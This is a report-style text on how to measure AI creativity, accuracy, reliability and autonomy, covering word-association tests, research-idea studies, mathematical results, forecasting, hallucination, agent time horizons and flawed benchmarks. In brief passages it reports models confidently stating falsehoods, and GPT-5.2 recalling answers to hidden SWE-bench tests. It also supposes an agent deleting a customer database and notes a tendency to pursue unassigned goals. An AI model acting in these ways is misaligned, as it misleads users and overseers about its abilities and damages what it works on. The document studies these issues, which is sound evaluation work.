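Measuring efficiency means fixing the required result in advance, such as the correct tax bill for a return. This is difficult for creative work like novels, because different novelists are expected to write different books.

A creative product has to be both new and valuable. This rules out a random string of letters, which has no value, and a correct invoice, which is not new.

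Measuring novelty requires a reference set, the earlier work that the product has to differ from. Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. A schoolgirl who works out for herself that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees has had the first kind of idea. A tester can usually find out what she had been taught, but it is much harder to find out what a language model's training data contains, so an idea that looks original may come from an obscure paper the model was trained on.

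Measuring value requires a judge, such as a panel of experts, a market or a program that checks proofs. Judges disagree, and their verdicts change. *Moby-Dick* sold poorly in Herman Melville's lifetime, but critics now count it among the great American novels.

Boden also described three ways of producing new ideas:

- **Combinational creativity** joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a metaphor does.
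- **Exploratory creativity** finds something new within accepted rules, such as a new chess opening.
- **Transformational creativity** changes the rules. Geometers did this in the 19th century when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found that consistent geometries remained.

Transformational work is the hardest to test, because the available judges learned their standards under the old rules. Nearly all existing tests cover the other two types.

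### Is creativity just intelligence?

Burnell and colleagues think creativity may be only a general feature of intelligent behavior. If so, a separate creativity score would add little to a good measure of problem solving.

In people, intelligence and creativity are partly separate. Kyung Hee Kim's 2005 review of 21 studies found an average correlation of only 0.17 between intelligence and creativity scores. This is weaker evidence of separation than it seems, because a noisy creativity test would correlate weakly with intelligence even if the two were closely related.

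A more practical reason to keep creativity as a dimension is that results on accuracy tests may not predict results on creative tasks, even if both draw on the same underlying ability. Most accuracy tests have an answer key, whereas a creative task may have many good answers that the tester hasn't thought of.

### Divergent-thinking tests

Psychologists often measure creativity by testing divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas in response to an open question. In the alternate uses task, people list unusual uses for an everyday object. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* gives the example of a brick, where building a house is a typical answer and using it as a paperweight is a more creative one. Raters usually score the answers by hand, so the scores depend on their taste. People who give more answers also have more chances to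 include an original one.

The divergent association task removes the raters. The test taker writes ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, and a computer calculates how far apart their meanings are. It does this with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers derived from the company each word keeps in a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "cat" and "dog", get similar numbers. In *CreativityPrism* (2025), the score is:

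score = 1 − average similarity between pairs of words

The score is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of words, which researchers often multiply by 100. Suppose someone writes only "cat", "dog" and "ocean", and the similarities of the three pairs are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3. The average is 0.4, so the score is 60. Replacing "dog" with "justice" would raise the score.

The largest comparison between people and models uses this test. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models released between January 2023 and June 2025 with 100,000 people. Several models, including GPT-4, beat the human average, but none reached the average of the more creative half of the people, and the top tenth scored even higher.

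That average, the mean of the top half, is at about the 79th percentile if scores follow a bell curve. In a separate experiment, the researchers raised GPT-4's temperature, which makes the model choose less likely words more often. At the highest temperature, its average score was 85.6, higher than 72 percent of the human scores. So the best models scored somewhat higher than the typical person but clearly lower than the most creative people.

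Other studies report very different figures. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 outscored 96 percent of humans on the same test. They set the model to choose the most likely word at every step, which produces nearly the same list each time, so the result depends heavily on one good list. Scores also depend on the instructions. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues raised GPT-4's score by telling it to choose words with varied origins.

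In *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, Huang, Liu and Yang (2026) reviewed research published up to June 2026 and found that models beat the average person in most independent comparisons of divergent thinking. The lead ranged from about 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations. On a bell curve, those leads correspond to outscoring 69 percent and more than 99 percent of people. The review attributes some of the advantage to models producing more answers, and notes that the best people stay ahead in large samples. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) found a similar pattern with a different word-association test. Leading models matched ordinary people, but the best person scored 0.850 and the best model 0.825.

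### What the word tests miss

These comparisons mostly cover older models, and newer ones may well have passed the top human scores. Such scores would be weaker evidence of creativity than they seem, however. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) questions whether the word-distance test measures creativity in models at all, since it mainly captures novelty. The paper supports this by comparing models with two uncreative programs, one that draws random words from a dictionary and one designed to pick words that score highly on the test.

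Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues used a related measure, the distance between the meanings of words within a text, to compare haikus by people and by models. The human poems scored higher. But haikus traditionally describe nature, and people strayed from that subject more than models did at ordinary settings, so the measure may have rewarded people for going off topic.

People who score high on a word test also tend to show other signs of creativity, such as high scores on the alternate uses task. A tester can't assume the same link in a model, which may have read about the test. Apparently for this reason, *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) used two versions of the instructions, one that names the test and one that only describes the task. Scores don't follow general ability, even within one company's products. GPT-4-turbo did notably worse than the earlier GPT-4.

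Ranking models' creativity by asking each for ten unrelated nouns makes as little sense as hiring a designer that way.

### Experts judge research ideas

Expert judges can assess value as well as novelty. The best-known study of this kind, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), compared research proposals by people and by an AI agent. It recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Some wrote proposals, and 79 reviewed proposals without knowing who or what had written them.

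The reviewers saw 49 ideas from each of three sources: human experts, the AI agent, and the AI agent with a human expert choosing among its ideas. The agent looked up related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The agent's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.84 for the experts' ideas. Reviewers rated the AI's ideas slightly less feasible, but that difference was not statistically significant.

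The human baseline was respectable but not the best these researchers could do. Participants said on average that their submitted idea ranked around the top 43 percent of their own past ideas. A researcher who picks one project a year from dozens of possibilities would be harder to beat.

A proposal is also only a promise. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same team recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. The team assigned the ideas at random, and other experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the average scores changed between proposal and finished project:

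| Measure | AI ideas | Expert ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The AI's ideas dropped significantly more in score than the experts' ideas on every measure. For effectiveness, the AI's ideas scored 6.00 as proposals and 4.13 as finished projects, while the experts' ideas scored 4.83 and 4.78. The difference between the finished projects was not statistically significant, so the experiment shows that the AI's lead disappeared, but not that the experts' ideas were better. The most likely reason for the larger drop is that reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether it will work, and the AI was good at writing proposals that encouraged optimistic guesses.

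The results of both studies are out of date, because the ideas date from 2024 and models have improved enormously since then, but the design is still the best one to copy. TasteVal is newer but narrower, covering only the design and interpretation of experiments on a given problem.

### Discoveries in mathematics

Mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with judges, because a proof is either valid or not. The novelty of a solution is also easier to establish when experts have tried and failed for decades to solve the problem.

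One such problem, posed by Paul Erdős in 1946, is to place n points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with unit spacing, each point away from the edge has four neighbors at that distance, which gives about 2n pairs. If the spacing shrinks to one-fifth of a unit, each such point has 12 neighbors at unit distance, because 3² + 4² = 5² adds eight diagonal ones, and the total rises to about 6n pairs. Finer grids can do better still, but Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than grids. More exactly, the number of pairs would grow more slowly than n raised to any fixed power greater than 1.

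In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

The Jacobian conjecture had been disproved by July. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant describes how much a map stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Someone checking a counterexample has to calculate the determinant and then find two different inputs with the same output, because no map can send that output back to both inputs.

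A counterexample found with the AI model Fable shows that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Trying formulas until one worked would have shown efficiency. But if that method was highly unlikely to succeed, the search probably had some guidance about where to look, which is much of what people mean by creativity in mathematics.

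In December Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of algebraic objects called class groups. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), a team of AI agents did the work, the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided them, and a computer checked the main theorems.

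People contributed to all three results, at least by asking the question. Erdős's problem lasted 80 years because it was simple to state and connected to a lot of other mathematics, and finding such problems is also creative work. In Boden's terms, the first two results look exploratory, since they settle questions inside existing mathematics. They are still major discoveries by ordinary standards, of a kind that few mathematicians ever make.

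They don't provide a success rate, however, because a list of famous solutions leaves out the problems on which the models failed.

### METR's evaluation-design test

Models do much worse at inventing something when the only judge is a person experienced in that work. In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that covers both easily checked work and work that calls for judgment. One new task was to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff, who design such evaluations for a living, scored the results.

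Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that none of the AI-designed evaluations were considered useful. METR's own ratings were slightly more favorable. It rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if a design can barely meet a minimum standard without being one that a researcher would choose to run.

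This finding is narrower than the mathematical ones because it concerns one type of design, and the judges work for one organization with particular needs. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR had only a few tasks of this kind, which makes the rate of improvement hard to predict. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

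Still, it fits other observations. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on an open-ended research task in June, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. A mathematician working on an open conjecture faces neither problem, because the conjecture already defines success.

### Does checkability explain the difference?

A common explanation is that models are most inventive where someone can check the results quickly. Checking could help in three ways:

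- **In training.** A developer can run reinforcement learning millions of times on mathematics or code, where a program does the checking, but not on choices whose success takes years to judge.
- **During the work.** A system that can recognize a failed proof can discard it and try again. One that can't recognize a dull research idea has no reason to stop at the hundredth idea rather than the first.
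- **In measurement.** A valid proof gets full credit even if it surprises everyone, while a surprising research plan may get a low score from judges who don't see its point.

Opus 5.0's TasteVal score dropped when the testers hid the scoring method. The drop fits this explanation, since only the feedback changed, but it is weak evidence.

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* suggests two other explanations for uneven skill on software tasks: how closely a task resembles the training data, and its "hill climbability", meaning whether a system can improve its answer in small steps. Tasks with either property are usually also easy to check, so the effects of all three are difficult to separate. A useful experiment would compare tasks that are easy to check but offer no partial progress, such as guessing a password, with tasks that offer steady feedback of doubtful quality,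 such as revising an essay for a panel of readers.

The gap may not be permanent, even if checkability explains it. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. He points to a benchmark in which models and experts rate more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, models would match the experts in the first half of 2028. Todd thinks hard-to-check skills are only a couple of years behind, though he accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than the rest.

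He is probably right that models are improving at both kinds of work, and METR's move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in one year supports this. But the philosophy benchmark doesn't measure how often models have strong ideas, because rating an argument is a different skill from thinking of one. It does show that models are getting better at rating arguments, which should eventually help them discard their own weak ideas.

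### Sameness across outputs

Every test so far scores one product at a time, so it misses the most distinctive weakness of AI creativity, which is a lack of variety across outputs. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* observes that a model's individual outputs may seem creative while the whole collection is highly uniform.

When Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues ran the word test repeatedly, 70 percent of GPT-4's lists contained "microscope" and 60 percent contained "elephant". More than 90 percent of GPT-4-turbo's lists contained "ocean". People's most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4 percent of their lists. GPT-4's lists still scored well because the words within each list were varied, and the formula compares words only within a list.

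The same thing happened with research ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, the agent generated 4,000 rough ideas on a topic, but only about 200 were distinct.

Using several models doesn't solve the problem of repetitive answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers compared time to a river or, less often, to a weaver. Models from different companies may converge because they learn from much of the same text and go through similar training afterward.

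People who use AI can also produce work that is more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories. Some could ask GPT-4 for up to five ideas. Readers rated this group's stories 8.1 percent higher for novelty and 9.0 percent higher for usefulness than stories written without AI, and less creative writers gained the most. But the AI-assisted stories were more similar to one another.

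Whether higher-rated ideas are better than more varied ones depends on how many ideas the user needs. Suppose 100 people each propose a name for a café, and a judge gives the names an average of 5 out of 10. A model is asked 100 times, and its answers average 7 but include only four different names. The model would be more useful to someone opening one café, while a city with 100 new cafés would get more from the people because it needs more than four names.

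Developers can reduce the repetition somewhat. Raising the temperature made GPT-4's word lists more varied and increased their scores, but Chen and Ding found that it made other models' results less stable. Telling the system to avoid earlier answers can also help if it has access to them.

A fair comparison would give people and machines the same brief many times, have blind judges identify the products that meet a set standard, and count how many of those are distinct. Judges should assess research ideas only after someone has carried them out. The result, distinct successes per hundred attempts, would be close to a unit of measurement for creativity, which currently has none.

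## Measuring accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is easier to score than creativity because the tester has an answer key. But two systems with the same share of correct answers can differ greatly in usefulness. A tester also needs to know which errors each system makes, whether it makes them every time, and whether its stated confidence is lower on answers that are more likely to be wrong.

Suppose an insurer tests two programs on 100 claims, 10 of them fraudulent. Program A approves everything. Program B catches every fraud but also flags 10 honest claims. Both classify 90 claims correctly, so both have 90% accuracy.

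If a missed fraud costs $5,000 and checking a false alarm costs $50, A's errors cost $50,000 and B's cost $500.

To measure reliability, the insurer runs B five times on the same claims. If B flags the same 10 honest claims every time, it gets 90 claims right in all five runs. If it flags a random 10 each time, it gets only about 60 right in all five, although its accuracy in each run is still 90 percent. Random errors have the advantage that a majority vote over the five runs would get only about one claim wrong.

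If B makes 10 errors in 100 decisions and reports 90 percent confidence in every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but staff can't tell which decisions to recheck. Suppose it instead reports 50 percent confidence in 20 decisions, including all 10 errors, and 100 percent in the other 80. It is still perfectly calibrated, but staff need to recheck only those 20. The ability to separate likely successes from likely failures is called discrimination.

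### Missed cancers and false alarms

The share of correct answers is a nearly useless measure in cancer screening. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* covers 249,402 Danish breast screenings and 2,033 cancers. A program that called every scan normal would have been right more than 99 percent of the time. Researchers therefore report sensitivity, the share of cancers screening catches, and specificity, the share of healthy cases it clears.

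*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the best trial of AI in this field. The Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read it and helped them detect suspicious areas.

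| Measure | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, and specificity was identical, so AI support didn't cause more false alarms. The radiologists also had less reading to do.

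Cancers diagnosed between screenings matter because a system can raise its sensitivity by finding slow-growing tumors that would never have caused harm. If it also catches dangerous ones, fewer cancers should appear between screenings. These cancers were 12 percent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 35 percent decrease to an 18 percent increase). Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to rule out an increase of 20 percent or more, and it narrowly did.

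The trial compares radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, so it doesn't show that a machine alone exceeds humans. At least one radiologist read each scan in both groups.

The Danish study tests a machine alone, by running AI on old scans and comparing its readings with those of the first radiologist to read each one. With its threshold set to match the radiologists' average specificity, the AI was about as accurate as one radiologist, though standard screening uses two. It caught 1,156 of the cancers that screening had originally found, compared with 1,252 for the first readers, but it also caught 117 that came to light only between screenings, compared with 39. The totals were close, at 1,273 and 1,291, but the mix differed, so the AI and the radiologists were partly catching different cancers, which helps explain why the two might work well together.

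### Calibration and the Brier score

The Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures calibration and discrimination together:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Here are three forecasts:

| Forecast | Stated probability | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
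| It will rain on Monday | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| The train will be late | 70% | No | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| The home team will win | 20% | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The average is 0.54/3, or 0.18. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. In the insurance example, program B scores 0.09 if it reports 90 percent confidence in everything and 0.05 if it singles out the 20 doubtful claims.

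Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. A forecaster who believes that rain is 70 percent likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, but a worse score of 0.30 by claiming that rain is certain.

Forecasting tournaments use the Brier score to compare AI with people. They have an unusual advantage as tests because nobody can train a model on answers that don't exist yet. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing comparison called ForecastBench, whose human experts are "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In October 2025 the superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. For a calibrated forecaster who is equally sure of every answer, those scores would mean being right about 91 and 89 percent of the time.

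Using a straight-line projection, the institute estimated at the time that models would catch up with the experts around November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028, so the experts' lead may be gone by now. A model that catches up still might not be forecasting independently, because on some questions it can do well by copying the price in a prediction market, which already combines many people's judgments.

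### Why language models state falsehoods

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to training and testing.

A model can learn spelling patterns during pretraining, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other facts. The paper proves, for a simplified setting, that a well-calibrated pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contains no errors.

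Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage that by giving the same zero for "I don't know" as for a wrong answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column here subtracts one point for each error:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer | Right minus wrong |
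|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, but the other model makes about a third as many errors, so it would be a far better choice for anyone relying on the answers.

Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty for errors in the question. If a correct answer earns one point, an error loses L points and a blank answer scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, for instance, the model should answer only if that chance is above 75 percent.

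They tested the effect by giving four models SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. A cautious version of each model drafted two answers to each question and declined to answer if they disagreed.

| Model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, cautious | Score with stated penalty of 1, normal | Score with stated penalty of 1, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
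| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Caution lowered every model's accuracy but raised every score when errors carried a stated penalty. With penalties of 3 or 9, all four normal models were badly overconfident even with the penalties stated. They scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalize a useful safeguard. Developers chasing those scores plausibly cause some of today's hallucination, but the experiment doesn't show how much. Users also rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, so a model has to estimate the stakes. SimpleQA mostly tests memory for obscure facts that few people would know either, though careful people are better than models at admitting when they don't know.

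### How errors compound

Small error rates matter more in long jobs. If a job has n steps that each succeed independently with probability p, and any failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing is pⁿ. A 99 percent success rate per step gives about a 37 percent chance of finishing 100 steps, while 99.9 percent gives about 90 percent. A worker who is slightly more accurate than a machine on each step could therefore be more than twice as likely to finish the job.

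Correcting mistakes helps as much as avoiding them. An agent that errs on 1 percent of steps but corrects nine in ten of those errors has an effective error rate of 0.1 percent, which gives it about a 90 percent chance of finishing a 100-step task with no uncorrected errors.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's time horizons, the lengths of task, in human working time, that agents complete half the time. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that human time:

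success rate = 0.5^(task length / 50% time horizon)

Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Its horizons at stricter standards would be much shorter:

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | About 1/3 | 19 minutes |
| 90% | About 1/7 | 9 minutes |
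| 99% | About 1/70 | 52 seconds |
| 99.9% | About 1/700 | 5 seconds |

The constant failure rate model fitted METR's early data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The model fitted human results less well. People completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so the model predicts that they would complete about 6 percent of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 percent. People may be better at recovering from mistakes, although mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

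In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve. The curve's extra parameter, k, equals 1 when the failure rate is constant and is below 1 when the rate falls as the task goes on. k was below 1 for every agent, mostly around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. For the agent in the table, a k of 0.6 would cut the 80 percent horizon from 19 minutes to 9 and the 99 percent horizon from 52 seconds to 3. The agent would also do better on tasks longer than an hour than the constant-rate model predicts.

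But a different curve fits METR's data slightly better and gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times as long. The data aren't enough to tell which curve is right, so nobody knows how long a task these agents can complete with the reliability that much real work requires.

The failure rate may only appear to fall during a task because the results mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant during each task, but half the tasks are easy, with a 50 percent horizon of four hours, and half are hard, with a horizon of 15 minutes. The agent would complete 45 percent of one-hour tasks and 36 percent of two-hour tasks. A single constant rate that fit the one-hour result would predict only 20 percent for two-hour tasks. The agent exceeds that prediction because nearly all the two-hour tasks it completes are easy ones. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that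 curves like METR's can't distinguish this mixture from a failure rate that really falls within each task.

Zhao also tested an assumption behind all these interpretations, that the first half of a long task is as hard as the same work done alone. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, did chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer fed into the next. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of a 24-step chain, but in only 573 of 800 runs when the same steps began a 48-step chain. Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second small model showed an even larger drop at longer lengths. The experiment used artificial tasks and no frontier models, but it shows that multiplying success rates measured on short tasks can overestimate an agent's reliability on long ones.

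### Running the same task five times

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured reliability by running 15 models five times on each of 191 tasks. Of these, 165 came from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 were checked tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and prompted the agents to estimate their confidence.

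Success over repeated runs can be measured as the chance that an agent succeeds at least once or the chance that it succeeds every time. For an agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time, independently on each run, these chances over five runs are 99.97 percent and 33 percent. The first measure is appropriate for a programmer who can pick the version that works, and the second for an airline that lets software issue refunds.

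Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' accuracy had improved greatly over two years, but their reliability had made only small gains, with moderate improvement on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Agents handled tool failures well, but rewording the same request disrupted them more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's scores, lists accuracies from 16.7 to 80.0 percent, but overall reliability varies less, from 0.69 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The most accurate agent's reported confidence was a poor guide to whether it had succeeded. Across pairs of one success and one failure, its confidence was higher for the success only 54 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

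Part of the small gain in reliability comes from how the study defines consistency. An agent's consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate over the five runs. An agent that always fails scores 1, as does one that always succeeds, while one that succeeds in four of the five runs scores 0.36. An agent can therefore become much more useful while its consistency falls. This definition is reasonable for a measure meant to be independent of accuracy, but an employer would learn more from the share of tasks completed in all five runs.

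The study tested no people, so it can't show whether agents are less reliable than employees, whose performance also varies. The newest models it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the best available.

Averages can also hide rare disasters, which is why Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score. An agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and deletes a customer database the other 1 percent would still have an excellent average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability to the measures for agents that act on the world, which seems right given how much repairing errors improves performance on long jobs.

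### When the test is wrong

All these measures require a correct answer key that the system hasn't seen. SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of programming ability for about a year and a half, but it met neither requirement. It contains 500 real problems from open-source software. The model is given a description of each problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers helped vet the problems.

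In February 2026 OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) withdrew the company's support for the benchmark, which OpenAI had itself helped create. The best score had crept from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test were holding it back. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them:

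- **Tests that were too narrow** (35.5 percent) rejected working solutions over details. One required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned.
- **Tests that were too wide** (18.8 percent) checked for features that the description hadn't asked for.
- **Other flaws** accounted for the remaining 5.1 percent.

That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark, so a model that solves every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score roughly 84 percent. Near that score, a model that is better at programming may score no higher than a worse one.

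A model can score above the ceiling if it remembers the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the problem description didn't specify, and GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. When prompted, GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google could all reproduce original fixes or details of the problems from memory.

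The audit covered only problems that o3 had trouble with, so it probably missed some tests that accept wrong solutions, which would mostly be among the problems o3 solved. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in which tests people use, but the independent Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" too.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In July, OpenAI retracted that recommendation too, calling almost 30 percent of its tests broken, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported.

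Wrong answer keys distort measured calibration as well as accuracy, because a system that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident when the key marks it wrong. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, and removing those tasks noticeably improved the models' measured calibration.

When machines are compared with people, wrong answer keys tend to hide a real lead because they take more points from whichever side would have answered correctly more often. Testers can catch many wrong keys by asking experts to review the questions that strong systems and skilled people both fail. Leaked answers usually help only the machine, so they can give it a false lead.

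## Measuring autonomy

People can leave an agent alone for longer when it makes fewer uncorrected errors, so autonomy depends partly on reliability. But "autonomy" has three meanings, and a system can have a lot of one kind and very little of another:

- **Completing long tasks unaided** is an ability. A builder who can refit a kitchen without advice has more of it than one who can only put up a shelf.
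- **Acting without approval** is a permission. The same builder may have to ask the owner before spending more than $500.
- **Setting one's own goals** means deciding what to work on in the first place. The builder doesn't do this, because the owner chose the kitchen.

A thermostat turns the heating on and off all winter without human help, but it can do only one simple job, and a person chose the temperature.

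Testers know least about goal-setting, because nearly every benchmark supplies the goal. Goal-setting can mean the ability to choose a worthwhile problem, as a scientist does, or the tendency to pursue an aim that nobody assigned. A system could have the tendency without the ability. METR tested part of the ability by asking models to design new AI evaluations. Most measurements of autonomy concern long tasks and permission instead.

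### A scale of permission

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of permission by the role that remains for the user. The last column applies them to an agent that pays a firm's invoices.

| Level | User's role | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs, and the agent helps on request | The bookkeeper asks the agent to read the total on one invoice |
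| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do the work, and either can take over | They share the pile, and the bookkeeper can take back any invoice |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | The agent asks which suppliers to pay first |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only in risky or agreed cases | The agent asks before paying more than $10,000 |
| 5 | Observer | The agent acts alone, and the user can watch or stop it | The bookkeeper reads the log and has an off switch |

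(The labels can confuse readers of Morris and colleagues, whose "consultant" is an AI that advises a person. Here the consultant is the user.)

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy level as a design decision, separate from what the agent can do. A company could sell the same model as both a level 2 writing assistant and a level 5 spam filter. The level therefore describes a product or its settings, and a high level is not evidence that the underlying model exceeds people at anything.

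There are good reasons to give a very capable system little autonomy. Suppose an agent pays 999 of every 1,000 invoices correctly, and a person can check a payment for $2. If a wrong payment loses $50,000, the expected loss is $50 per invoice, so checking is well worth it. If a wrong payment loses $100, the expected loss is 10 cents, so checking would waste money. A sensible owner would put the agent at level 4 in the first case and level 5 in the second, though it is equally capable in both.

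Sometimes the law requires a named person to sign. An owner may also lack evidence about how a new system behaves, or want to make the decisions personally. A novelist might keep an excellent writing program at level 1 for the last reason.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of an agent's ability to work alone is its time horizon, the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. Task length is reasonable to measure because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for single steps, as METR observed in an accompanying post.

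METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. **Time people on each task.** METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to finish as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which for three attempts is the cube root of the three times multiplied together.
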